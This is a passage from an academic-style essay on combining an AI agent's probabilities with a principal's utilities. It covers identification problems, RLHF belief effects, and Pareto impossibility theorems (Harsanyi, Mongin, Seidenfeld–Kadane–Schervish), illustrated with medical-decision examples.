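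Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the patient's wishes and her way of pursuing them adds almost nothing to the program, so an explanation on which she wants to stay ill and chooses perversely is about as simple as one on which she wants to get well and chooses sensibly. Explanations on which she wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what she does, are among the simplest of all. A realistic explanation has to specify each of her biases, including why an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it must therefore be longer, but they do not prove this.

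An agent therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as reasoning well, which observation alone cannot supply. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. A language model trained on human writing probably picks them up too, so the worst cases in the theorem are unlikely in practice. Disagreements between people are a more realistic danger. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

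### Beliefs behind preference labels

Developers also train AI systems on people's choices between two examples of a system's behaviour, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether these choices depend on what people believe the system can do. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car obeying the law and safely overtaking, and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one faster car and one more cautious car in each pair.

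Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The experiment is therefore modest evidence about how large the effect is in practice, but it does show that beliefs can change these choices, because only the video differed between the groups.

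A system will misjudge a person's values if it infers them from her choices without accounting for her beliefs. Suppose a person thinks a crash is 100 times as bad as the time saved by driving fast is good, and believes that driving fast has a 2% chance of causing a crash. She drives slowly, because the expected harm is twice the value of the time saved. If the system assumes that she shares its own estimate of 0.5%, it will conclude that she thinks a crash is more than 200 times as bad. Later, when the system is driving and the chance of a crash at high speed really is 0.5%, it will drive slowly, although by her values it should drive fast.

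Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent crossed a grid with deadly cliffs and sometimes moved at random. They varied both the true rate of random moves and the rate assumed by the simulated person judging the agent. When half its moves were random, the agent scored −7.4 if she knew this and −8.5 if she assumed it never moved at random, because it then learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But when a tenth of its moves were random, it scored higher if she assumed there were none (3.1) than if she knew the true rate (1.5). The researchers recommend telling people about a system's limitations and showing them its latest behaviour while they judge it.

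### Concepts the agent does not share

The principal's utilities apply to outcomes as she thinks of them, and the agent's model may divide outcomes up differently. Suppose a hospital's system gives an operation a 0.7 chance of success, and the combined rule recommends operating because that is worth 70 to the principal and declining is worth 60. The hospital counts an operation as a success if the implant is still in place after a year, while the principal means that she can walk without pain. If 70 of 100 patients keep the implant and only 50 of those walk without pain, operating is worth 50 to her and she should decline. The error comes from treating two different events as the same one, even though her utilities and the hospital's records are both correct.

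*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses a related problem mathematically. Its model of a person includes the terms in which she thinks, her values in those terms, and her beliefs about what an AI system has done. The model is *complete* if any two sets of values that would lead her to give the same feedback also assign the same value to everything the system might do. The designer can then infer from her feedback how she values each of those things, but this result assumes that the designer already knows how she thinks and what she believes.

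Translation is hardest when the agent's model contains nothing that matches the principal's concept. A patient may want above all to restore the balance of her bodily humours. An agent with modern medical knowledge gives no treatment any chance of doing that, so this part of her utility function ranks all treatments equally. The agent would have to work out what she would want if she gave up the theory, and neither her utilities nor its probabilities specify that.

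### Ways to tell them apart

The easiest reply to the identification problem is to ask the principal a hypothetical question. Suppose a designer asks her to imagine that the chance of success is r, and to say what value of r would make operating and declining equally good. If her utilities are 100, 0 and 60, she will answer 0.6. If they are the rescaled ones, she will answer 0.27, since 160r = 96r + 24(1 − r) at that point. Her answer therefore shows which set of utilities is hers, which no real choice could do. Tsakas traces this approach to the economist Edi Karni and colleagues, and the standard gamble in medicine also relies on stated chances. Baccelli notes that strict adherents of revealed preference would not allow verbal reports, because they accept only choices as evidence. But the designer of an AI system has no reason to be so strict.

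The method depends on her accepting the imagined chance as stated. If she privately moves it halfway towards the 0.8 she believes, she will treat a stated 0.4 as 0.6 and be indifferent at 0.4. The designer will then record a utility of 40 for declining instead of 60, and the two acts will have equal expected utility at the agent's probability of 0.4.

When asking about the state itself is unreliable, side information can help. Tsakas suggests using something related to the state in which the person has no further stake. Suppose the paralysed man has joined a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She makes two bets on which he got, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which he got, so these bets reveal her beliefs. Suppose they show that she puts the chance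 of placebo at 0.2 if he recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't. For these to average out to 0.5, she must think he has a 0.25 chance of recovering overall. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of placebo gives 0.1, which is her belief about his recovery without the drug. Once that belief is known, her utilities can be inferred from her ordinary choices.

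Alternatively, the designer can assume state-independence and accept the risk. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes this assumption as "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", which is true if choices are the only evidence. The assumption is still more plausible in some cases than in others. If declining feels the same to the principal whether or not the operation would have worked, and she will never find out, she has little reason to value declining at 96 in one case and 24 in the other. If the operation's success depends on how strong her heart is, she may have a good reason, and the designer should ask about her heart separately.

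### Learning the value of whole acts

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes not separating the two. Its robot learns a single function from the person's choices, without assuming state-independence. This function gives the value of a whole act, described by what the act would lead to in each state. If her choices fit a state-independent utility, the function can still be rewritten as probabilities times utilities, but the method doesn't rely on this. In the running example, the robot would learn that operating is worth 80 and declining 60, so it would operate.

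This avoids the identification problem, but it leaves no place for the agent's probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain why economists recover preferences instead of only summarising behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the rate, so past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict how owners would respond to tax rates Denmark had never tried. An agent that knows more than its principal is in a similar position, since it has to act on evidence she has never had to weigh. The retail employee who thinks 30% of customers are lying asks for products back. A robot that has learned only the value of his acts will also ask for them back, even from a customer whose record shows she is almost certainly honest.

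## Why no separate combination of beliefs and values respects every unanimous preference

Suppose a designer knows the agent's probabilities and knows the principal's utilities exactly, with none of her beliefs mixed in. Combining the two settles every choice, but sometimes rules out an act that everyone involved prefers.

### A bet that both sides want

A principal who takes a bet gains 1 unit of utility in state 1 and loses 1 in state 2. Another party takes the opposite side, losing 1 unit of utility in state 1 and gaining 1 in state 2. Each party cares only about its own utility. The principal gives state 1 a probability of 0.8, and the other party gives it 0.2.

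| Probabilities | Utilities | Expected utility of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's | Principal's | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Other party's | Other party's | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Other party's | Principal's | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| Principal's | Other party's | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 |

Both parties want the bet, but combining one party's probabilities with the other's utilities leads to rejecting it, whichever party supplies the probabilities.

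*Ex ante Pareto* is the condition that if everyone prefers one act to another before the outcome is known, the collective or combined ranking must place that act higher too. The last two rows of the table violate this condition.

A compromise can also override a unanimous preference. Suppose a bookmaker charges each side 0.1 for arranging the bet. Each party still expects to gain 0.5, but their payoffs now add up to −0.2 in both states. A collective that adds their utilities with equal weight therefore rejects the bet, whatever probability it assigns to state 1.

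### Spurious unanimity

The parties agree about the bet only because their beliefs and values both differ, so that they agree for opposite reasons. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. He imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods and visitors that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The rest love the old way of life but also want the bridge, because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience.

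His general construction needs one event E and two outcomes, c and c′. Act *a* leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, and act *b* does the reverse. For anyone with probabilities P and utilities U, the expected utility of *a* minus that of *b* is

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′))

Suppose one person thinks E more likely than not and prefers c, while another thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′. Both factors are positive for the first person and negative for the second, so the product is positive for each and both prefer *a*. If we combine one person's probabilities with the other's utilities, the product is negative and the preference for *a* is reversed.

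Mongin shows that in Savage's framework any difference in beliefs is enough for this construction, even if both probabilities are on the same side of one half. Savage's axioms imply that an event with positive probability can be split into smaller events in any proportion. Suppose the principal gives E a probability of 0.62, the other party gives it 0.58, and both agree that a certain die is fair and independent of E. The event "E happens and the die doesn't show a six" then has a probability of about 0.52 for the principal and 0.48 for the other party, which puts them on opposite sides of one half, as the construction requires.

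Spurious unanimity can also arise when the parties rank the basic outcomes the same way. Suppose two patients both rank a successful operation first, declining second and a failed operation last. On a scale where failure is worth 0 and success 100, the first values declining at 60 and the second at 30. Let c be declining, and let c′ be a lottery with a 45% chance of a successful operation and a 55% chance of a failed one. The lottery is worth 45 to both, so the first patient prefers c and the second prefers c′. Spurious unanimity is therefore possible whenever two people's probabilities differ and their utilities differ by more than the choice of zero and unit.

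### Who the second party may be

In the medical example, the other party might be an agent with its own goals. Suppose the patient gives the operation a 0.8 chance of success and values declining at 60, as before. A surgical system gives it a 0.4 chance, but its training has biased it toward operating, and it values declining at only 30. Both prefer operating, the patient by 80 to 60 because she is confident of success, and the system by 40 to 30 because it is less averse to failure than she is. The combined rule uses the system's 0.4 and the patient's 60, so it declines.

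Such cases need not be rare. Suppose the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.4, and the values that the patient and the system place on declining are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100. Both prefer operating in 32% of cases, when her value is below 80 and the system's is below 40. The combined rule leads to declining in half of those cases, when her value is above 40.

The second party could also be the agent's developer. A company that earns a fee for every operation prefers operating whatever the odds, so it agrees with every patient who wants to go ahead. Whenever the combined rule recommends against an operation that such a patient wants, it goes against a preference that she and the company share. Few people would object to the rule for that reason, and whether spurious agreement deserves respect is a separate question from whether a rule respects it.

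Or there may be a second principal, such as a spouse, a business partner or another user of the same system. The agent then has to combine two people's utilities, using probabilities that may belong to neither of them. If both principals give state 1 a probability of 0.8 and the agent gives it 0.4, the agent can go against a preference that both principals hold for the same reasons.

Now suppose there is one principal and the agent has no goals of its own. Only she has preferences, so ex ante Pareto requires the combined rule to rank options as she does ex ante. In the running example, she prefers operating but the combined rule ranks declining higher, which violates the condition without any spurious unanimity. If she and the agent assign different probabilities to any event, she and the combined rule will rank some pair of options differently, such as a prize if the operation would succeed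 and the same prize with a known chance of 0.6. The combined rule therefore satisfies the condition on every choice only if the agent's probabilities are the same as hers, and then she has no use for them. Policy alignment satisfies the condition because, under it, the agent's acts are evaluated by her own beliefs.

We could treat the agent as a party whose preferences come from its own probabilities and the principal's utilities. The combined rule would then rank acts exactly as the agent does, so it could never go against a preference that the principal and the agent share. But it would meet the condition only because one of the two parties, the agent, decides everything.

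### When everyone has the same probabilities

Respecting unanimity is easy when beliefs do not differ. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and a collective all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the collective is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the collective's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

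Here u₀ is the collective's utility, uᵢ is person i's utility, and the weights aᵢ and the constant b are fixed numbers. The indifference condition means that the collective's valuation of an option can depend only on how much each individual values it. Under expected utility, the collective's valuation of a half-and-half lottery between two options is the average of its valuations of the two. A function with both properties has to be a weighted sum.

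For example, if a patient values declining at 60, her husband values it at 30, and each gets half the weight, then declining is worth 45 to the couple. They should choose the operation if the chance of success is above 0.45.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI system that serves everybody. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that the system should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.) The post argues that the system has to add up people's utilities, because any other method could lead it to a choice that is bad for all of them. That follows if everyone agrees on the odds. When their beliefs differ, adding up utilities no longer prevents such choices, as the bet with the bookmaker's fee shows.

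### Two parties with different probabilities

When beliefs differ, the result depends on which version of the Pareto condition the collective must satisfy. *Weak Pareto* requires it to prefer an act if everyone strictly prefers that act. *Strong Pareto* also requires it to be indifferent if everyone is, and to prefer an act if at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

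*On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, 1989) settled the case of two parties. Its theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, that their utilities are state-independent, that their probabilities differ, and that their utilities differ by more than the choice of zero and unit. It also assumes that the acts include lotteries with known odds. Under these conditions, the only expected-utility preferences that satisfy weak Pareto are those of the two parties themselves.

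Their example has an event E and three prizes. Everyone gives the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, so we can plot each party as a point (p, u), where p is the party's probability for E and u is its utility for the middle prize. The principal is at (0.1, 0.1) and the other party is at (0.3, 0.4). A collective that maximises expected utility is also a point on this graph, and we want to know which points respect every preference the two parties share.

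Two pairs of acts are enough to find out:

- Act A gives a 50% chance of the middle prize, a 2.5% chance of the best prize, and otherwise the worst. It is worth 0.5u + 0.025.
- Act B gives a 75% chance of the best prize if E happens, and otherwise the worst. It is worth 0.75p.
- Act C gives a 44% chance of the best prize if E happens, and otherwise the worst. It is worth 0.44p.
- Act D gives a 3.6% chance of the best prize whether or not E happens, plus an 80% chance of the middle prize if E happens, and otherwise the worst. It is worth 0.8pu + 0.036.

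| Probability and utility | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal (0.1, 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Other party (0.3, 0.4) | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Other party's probability, principal's utility (0.3, 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.132 | 0.060 |
| Principal's probability, other party's utility (0.1, 0.4) | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.068 |
| Halfway between the parties (0.2, 0.25) | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.088 | 0.076 |

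Both parties are indifferent between A and B. If we add a 1% chance of the best prize to A, both strictly prefer A. But combining the agent's probabilities with the principal's utilities (third row) still ranks B well above A, which violates weak Pareto. The opposite combination fails in the same way if we improve B instead.

The same argument rules out any point where A and B differ in value, because we can make the improvement as small as we like. A collective that satisfies weak Pareto must therefore value A and B equally. The points where it does so form the straight line u = 1.5p − 0.05, which passes through the two parties' points. Both mixtures are far from this line.

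Comparing A with B does not rule out the halfway point, which is on the line, but comparing C with D does. Both parties are indifferent between C and D too, and both prefer D if we add a 1% chance of the best prize to it. The halfway compromise still chooses C, which it values at 0.088, over the improved D, which it values at 0.086. The points where C and the original D are worth the same form a hyperbola, u = 0.55 − 0.045/p. The line and the hyperbola meet only at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), so no other point respects both comparisons.

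The curve arises because the value of D includes the product pu. This product is 0.01 for one party and 0.12 for the other, which average 0.065, but at the halfway point it is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Averaging the probabilities and utilities separately does not average their product, and the values of some acts depend on that product.

Any rule that takes its probabilities from one party and its utilities from the other violates weak Pareto if the parties differ in both and the theorem's other conditions hold. Weighting the two parties differently cannot avoid this, because the theorem rules out every separate combination except copying both probabilities and utilities from the same party.

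### Any number of parties

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the impossibility to groups of any size in Savage's framework. He later restated it in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* with lotteries as prizes, which makes the proof shorter. In his example, an insurer consults a panel of experts about which version of a new policy to sell. It doesn't know how to elicit their probabilities, so it asks which versions they prefer and tries to form its own ranking that respects their answers.

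The proof starts from Harsanyi's reasoning, which still applies to each party's expected utility for whole acts. The collective's expected utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Set everyone's utility for some one prize to zero. Now consider an act that gives a prize in state s and the zero prize in every other state. For acts of this kind, the weighted sum becomes

p₀(s) u₀ = a₁p₁(s) u₁ + … + aₙpₙ(s) uₙ

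where p₀ is the collective's probability and pᵢ is that of person i. An act that gives the same prize in every state has a value that does not depend on anyone's probabilities, so

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ

If we put the second equation into the first, we get

a₁(p₀(s) − p₁(s)) u₁ + … + aₙ(p₀(s) − pₙ(s)) uₙ = 0

Suppose the utility functions are *affinely independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The left side can then be zero for every prize only if each term is zero. So for each person, either the weight aᵢ is zero or the collective's probabilities are exactly that person's. At least one person must have a nonzero weight, and Mongin calls such a person a *probability dictator*.

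A similar argument applies when the probabilities are *linearly independent*, meaning that no person's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. The collective then shares the utilities of one person, the *utility dictator*. If both conditions hold, a single person dictates both probabilities and utilities. With only two parties, this happens whenever their probabilities differ and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposite, up to the choice of zero and unit, which agrees with the 1989 theorem.

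Strong Pareto makes all the weights positive. If the utilities are affinely independent, no collective preference then satisfies the conditions unless everyone has the same probabilities. Making one party a dictator also violates the conditions. Suppose the collective copies the principal, who is indifferent between two acts while the other party prefers the first. Strong Pareto requires the collective to prefer the first too. If the collective broke her ties in the other party's favour, the slightest improvement in the second act, in her view, would reverse its choice, however much the other party preferred the first. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't behave like that, because a small enough change to an act never reverses a strict preference.

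A collective that must be indifferent only when everyone else is can have a wider range of preferences, some of them absurd. For example, it may adopt one person's probabilities and reverse her utilities, so that its preferences are always the opposite of hers. Mongin calls her an *inverse dictator*. Weak Pareto excludes this when there is at least one pair of acts that everyone ranks the same way, and affine independence guarantees such a pair.

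With three or more parties, the independence conditions can fail, and then a real compromise may exist. Suppose a committee of three must choose between plans for a town garden or library, and each plan's result depends on whether the town wins a grant. The first member cares only about the garden and gives the grant a probability of 0.7. The second cares only about the library and gives it 0.6. The third cares about both equally and gives it 0.3. If the committee adds up their expected utilities, counting the second member's twice, it ranks plans as a single person would who gives the grant a probability of 0.5 and cares about the library one and a half times as much as the garden. That ranking respects every unanimous preference, although nobody on the committee has that probability or those utilities. This is possible because the third member's utility is the sum of the other two members'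 utilities.

### Fixed rules for every set of opinions

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, had earlier proved a related theorem about procedures. The later theorems take one set of people with given beliefs and values and ask what the collective may prefer. Hylland and Zeckhauser asked what general procedure a group could adopt before it knew its members' opinions. They imposed four conditions:

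1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on its members' values.
3. The procedure for beliefs respects unanimity, so that the group shares any beliefs on which its members all agree.
4. The whole procedure always leads to a Pareto-optimal choice, meaning that no other available act is better for everyone by their own lights.

They proved that only dictatorial procedures for beliefs satisfy all four.

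We can see why from Mongin's equation. When the members' utilities are independent, the group's probabilities must match those of every member whose utilities get any weight, so if the members' beliefs all differ, only one member can have weight. The first two conditions prevent the group from favouring different members in different cases. The group's beliefs cannot change when only its members' values do, and its values cannot change when only their beliefs do, so the same member must have all the weight in every case.

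The combined rule always uses the agent's beliefs, so it is already dictatorial about beliefs, and Hylland and Zeckhauser's conclusion about beliefs does not exclude it. It is excluded because the values would also have to come from the agent. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for a developer who wants one formula for pooling the beliefs of several experts and another for pooling the values of many users, because it applies to the formulas themselves and not only to particular sets of opinions.

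### Which conditions an AI system meets

A combined rule maximises expected utility by construction, so it meets the theorems' condition on the collective. Whether the other conditions hold depends on the people and the system.

The condition that the principal and agent have different beliefs fails if she adopts the agent's probabilities on hearing them. It therefore holds mainly when the two have different priors, when she distrusts the agent, or when the agent has no chance to tell her what it knows.

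**Different values.** A developer with a commercial interest meets this condition, and so does a second principal unless the two principals care about the same things to the same degree. An agent that has learned the principal's utilities imperfectly also meets it, since the theorems apply however small the difference is. An agent does not meet it if it has no goals or has exactly the principal's utilities.

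The impossibility depends on assuming that utilities are state-independent. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that if utilities may vary with the state without restriction, the collective can add up everyone's expected utilities. Both parties expect 0.6 from the opening bet, so the collective would value it at 1.2 and accept it. But allowing such utilities brings back the identification problem, because preferences then no longer determine anyone's probabilities.

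A designer could make the combined rule well defined by asking hypothetical questions, like the one about an imagined chance of success. Mongin tests a version of this method proposed by the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, and finds that it brings back most of the impossibility, though only for some states. With two parties, the collective's probability for any given state must equal one party's probability for it, unless both parties and the collective have essentially the same utilities in that state. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish extended their own theorem in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), and likewise reported that the conditions for a compromise between two parties remain very restrictive.

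For larger groups, the impossibility may apply in only some states. Mongin describes two holidaymakers, one adventurous and one quiet. In good weather, the adventurous one cares whether they go rock climbing or canoeing but not whether they picnic or swim, while the quiet one cares only whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither minds which of the four they do. Their utilities are independent in good weather and identical in bad weather, so the argument for a dictator applies only in good weather.

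The medical example has two states, so at most two people's probabilities can be linearly independent, and three outcomes, so at most two people's utilities can be affinely independent. A panel of three or more therefore can't meet either of Mongin's conditions in a decision this simple, and a compromise like the committee's may exist. Such a compromise becomes less likely as the decision gets more complicated. If the committee had to consider three or more states, the compromise would work only if its three sets of probabilities lay on a single straight line.

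Many people and many language models do not maximise expected utility, but the problem remains. Nakamura (2025) proves in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that even when people's beliefs are imprecise, the planner has to ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that everyone finds most plausible.

**A wide range of acts.** The theorems prove only that the combined rule violates the condition for some pair of acts, and a given system may never face such a pair. The proofs use lotteries such as D, which no hospital offers. A system that only ever chooses between operating and declining violates weak Pareto only for certain combinations of the patient's and the agent's probabilities and values, as in the case of the eager surgical system. If that system had valued declining at 50 instead of 30, it would have preferred declining,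 50 to 40, while the patient still wanted the operation, so there would have been no shared preference to violate. The wider an agent's powers, especially its power to make bets and contracts with others, the closer it comes to the setting of the theorems.

### How large the violations can be

The theorems allow no violation of unanimous preferences, however small. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) studies a collective that may violate them by a limited amount. If everyone likes x at least as much as y, the collective's utility for x may be lower than its utility for y by at most some number ε.

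Nascimento proves that a collective satisfies this condition exactly when some weighted sum of the individuals' utilities is within ε/2 of the collective's utility for every option. The hard part is showing that the condition implies such a weighted sum exists. The bound is ε/2 because, if the gap between the collective's utility and a weighted sum varies by at most ε across options, adding a suitable constant centres the gap on zero. When ε is zero, this is Harsanyi's theorem. Under some extra assumptions, which hold, for instance, when the options are all the lotteries over a finite list of prizes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation.

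The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the collective's utilities. If they run from 0 to 100, setting ε to 100 would permit any violation.

Part of Mongin's result also fails under this weaker condition. If everyone's utilities are within ε/2 of one person's, the collective can use that person's utilities with a weighted average of everyone's probabilities, and its expected utility will stay within ε/2 of the weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. Nobody has to be a probability dictator, even if the utilities and the probabilities are independent in Mongin's sense. There is still a utility dictator, though this matters less when everyone's utilities are so similar.

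The same reasoning limits how far the combined rule can go against a shared preference. Suppose an agent with probabilities q has learned the principal's utilities u imperfectly and uses v instead. If both parties like one act at least as much as another, the first act is at least as good by q and v. Replacing v with u changes the difference between the acts' expected utilities by at most the spread of u − v, which is its highest value over all outcomes minus its lowest. For example, if the agent values declining at 62, the principal values it at 60, and they agree about the other outcomes, the spread is 2. The combined rule, which uses q and u, would then rate the second act at most 2 points above the first.

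The difference in beliefs also limits the size of a violation. By her own p and u, the first act is also at least as good as the second. With two states and utilities from 0 to 100, replacing her p with the agent's q changes the difference between the acts' expected utilities by at most 200 × |p − q|. If she gives success a probability of 0.41 and the agent gives it 0.40, this limit is also 2. Because both limits apply, a large violation requires large differences in both beliefs and values.

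The objection thus barely affects the combined rule when the agent's values differ from the principal's only through small errors in learning them. It matters much more when the second party is a developer paid per operation, or another principal with different aims. For the eager surgical system, which values declining at 30, the values limit the violation to 30 and the beliefs limit it to 80. The actual violation is 20, because the combined rule values the operation at 40 and declining at 60, even though both parties prefer the operation.

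## Restricting the demand to respect unanimity

The impossibility theorems leave a designer one way to keep beliefs and values separate, which is to deny that every unanimous preference deserves respect. Mongin gave an argument for denying it that does not depend on the theorems. It concerns an observer who has to rank options for a group, and it has three premises:

1. The observer should have reasons for ranking one option above another.
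2. People's preferences between the options are not in themselves such reasons.
3. The observer can draw reasons only from those preferences and from people's own reasons for them.

Suppose everyone prefers the same option for conflicting reasons. By the second premise, the shared preference is not a reason. By the third, the observer can rely only on people's own reasons, which conflict. So the agreement gives the observer no reason to choose the option.

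In Mongin's bridge example, an international organisation will pay for a bridge as soon as the people agree to it. Everyone does agree, but only because two groups make opposite forecasts of how the bridge would affect the old way of life. The organisation cannot accept both forecasts, and if everyone shared either one, only one group would still want the bridge. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not use the agreement to justify building it. The organisation may have other grounds for building, since the conflicting reasons do not show that the bridge is bad.

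*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar agreement about a voting rule. Some voters support an amendment and the rest oppose it, and each side believes more than two-thirds of voters share its view. Everyone supports a two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Mongin points out that preferring books to exercise does not give anyone a claim on public money for libraries. But someone who thinks people are entitled to choose for themselves will treat a preference as a reason whatever the person's grounds for it. The third premise does not fit an expert agent, which has probabilities of its own. For such an agent, Mongin's argument removes one objection to overriding a spurious agreement, but the agent's knowledge has to justify doing so.

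### People with a stake and people with a duty

Whether a preference is a reason may depend on whose affairs are at stake. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes two people considering an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One gives the events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each puts the chance of success at 0.09, just below the 0.1 needed to break even, so both would turn it down. But if they average their probabilities for each event, each event has a probability of 0.5 and the chance of success is 0.25, so investing is worthwhile on the averaged probabilities.

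If the two would share the profits, Nehring thinks they should turn the investment down, and offers two defences of letting them. The "pluralist" defence is that rational people may start from different priors, so their disagreement does not show that either is mistaken. The "liberal" defence is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

Now suppose the two are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences no longer have any weight of their own, and their estimates matter only as information. Nobody has a right to make mistakes with a child's money, so Nehring thinks the trustees may act on the 0.25. Nehring acknowledges the odd result that a single trustee with either set of opinions should turn down an investment that the two together should make.

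In the running example, the patient and the surgical system both prefer the operation. The patient is deciding about her own body, while the system has a duty to her and no legitimate stake in the decision, so its preference adds no weight to hers. The combined rule therefore does no wrong merely by going against their agreement. But it also overrides the patient's own preference, which the liberal defence still protects.

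### Acts whose probabilities everyone accepts

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, kept the demand to respect unanimity but applied it to fewer acts. Their example is a duel that either of two gentlemen can still call off. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to having no duel and −5 to losing, which means death. If each is 85% sure that he will win, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, and both want to fight. But if we average their utilities, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not use the agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue that the duel should not take place.

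Their condition covers only acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such acts, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The weights on probabilities add up to 1 and can differ from the weights on utilities.

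The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem, because everyone uses the same probabilities for these acts. The proof of the result for beliefs starts from an event to which everyone gives a probability of 0.5. Everyone is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't, so society must also be indifferent and give the event a probability of 0.5.

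Next, suppose each person thinks that events F and G are equally likely, though people may disagree about how likely. Society must also think them equally likely. Otherwise we could construct an event whose probability, for each person and for society, was half the probability of F plus half the probability that G doesn't happen. Everyone would give this event probability 0.5, but society would not. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on the individuals' probabilities for it, and a similar argument about mixtures of events shows that it must be a weighted sum of those probabilities.

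The combined rule for one principal and one agent fits this pattern, with all the weight on the agent in the sum of probabilities and all the weight on the principal in the sum of utilities. It also meets the condition directly. Where the two agree on the probabilities of an act's outcomes, the rule combines those probabilities with the principal's utilities, so it ranks such acts exactly as she does. The patient and the eager surgical system disagree about the chance of success, so the condition does not cover their shared preference for operating, and the rule may recommend against it.

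A stronger version of the condition would require every weight to be positive. This would exclude the combined rule, which gives no weight to the agent's utilities or the principal's beliefs. Ignoring the agent's utilities seems right when the agent was built to serve the principal, but ignoring the principal's beliefs is harder to justify when she knows something the agent doesn't.

### When the principals agree with one another

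The combined rule satisfies the restricted condition only if the agent counts as one of the parties. If the principal is the only party, there is no disagreement about probabilities, so the condition applies to every act and requires society to use her beliefs.

The problem is more serious with several principals. Suppose a couple must decide together about an operation. Both give it a 0.8 chance of success, and the agent gives it 0.4. Both are indifferent between a prize if the operation would succeed and the same prize with a known chance of 0.8. The combined rule strictly prefers the known chance. Averaging the couple's beliefs could not produce this preference, since any average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. If a designer counted the agent as a third party, the parties would no longer all agree on the chance of success, but the couple would still agree with each other, and for the same reasons.

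Mongin's urn example shows that an observer may be right to override such an agreement. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. The event in question is that they have drawn an even number of white balls between them, either none or two.

Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, so she gives the event a probability of 0.1. Someone who has drawn a black ball gives it 0.9. If both people report 0.1, the observer can work out that both drew white balls and that the event has certainly happened, even though both people thought it unlikely.

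The same thing can happen with the couple's 0.8. Suppose both started with odds of 24 to 1 that the operation would succeed. Each then noticed a different warning sign and told only the agent about it. Each sign is six times as likely if the operation would fail as if it would succeed, so each of them now has odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If the two signs are independent given the result, an agent that starts from the same odds and knows of both signs should have odds of 24 to 36, a probability of 0.4.

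In Mongin's example, the case for overriding people disappears once they hear each other's probabilities, because each then realises that the other drew a white ball. The couple would likewise lower their probability to 0.4 if the agent told them about both signs, so it should tell them if it can. If they have heard everything it knows and still say 0.8, Mongin's example no longer supports overriding them.

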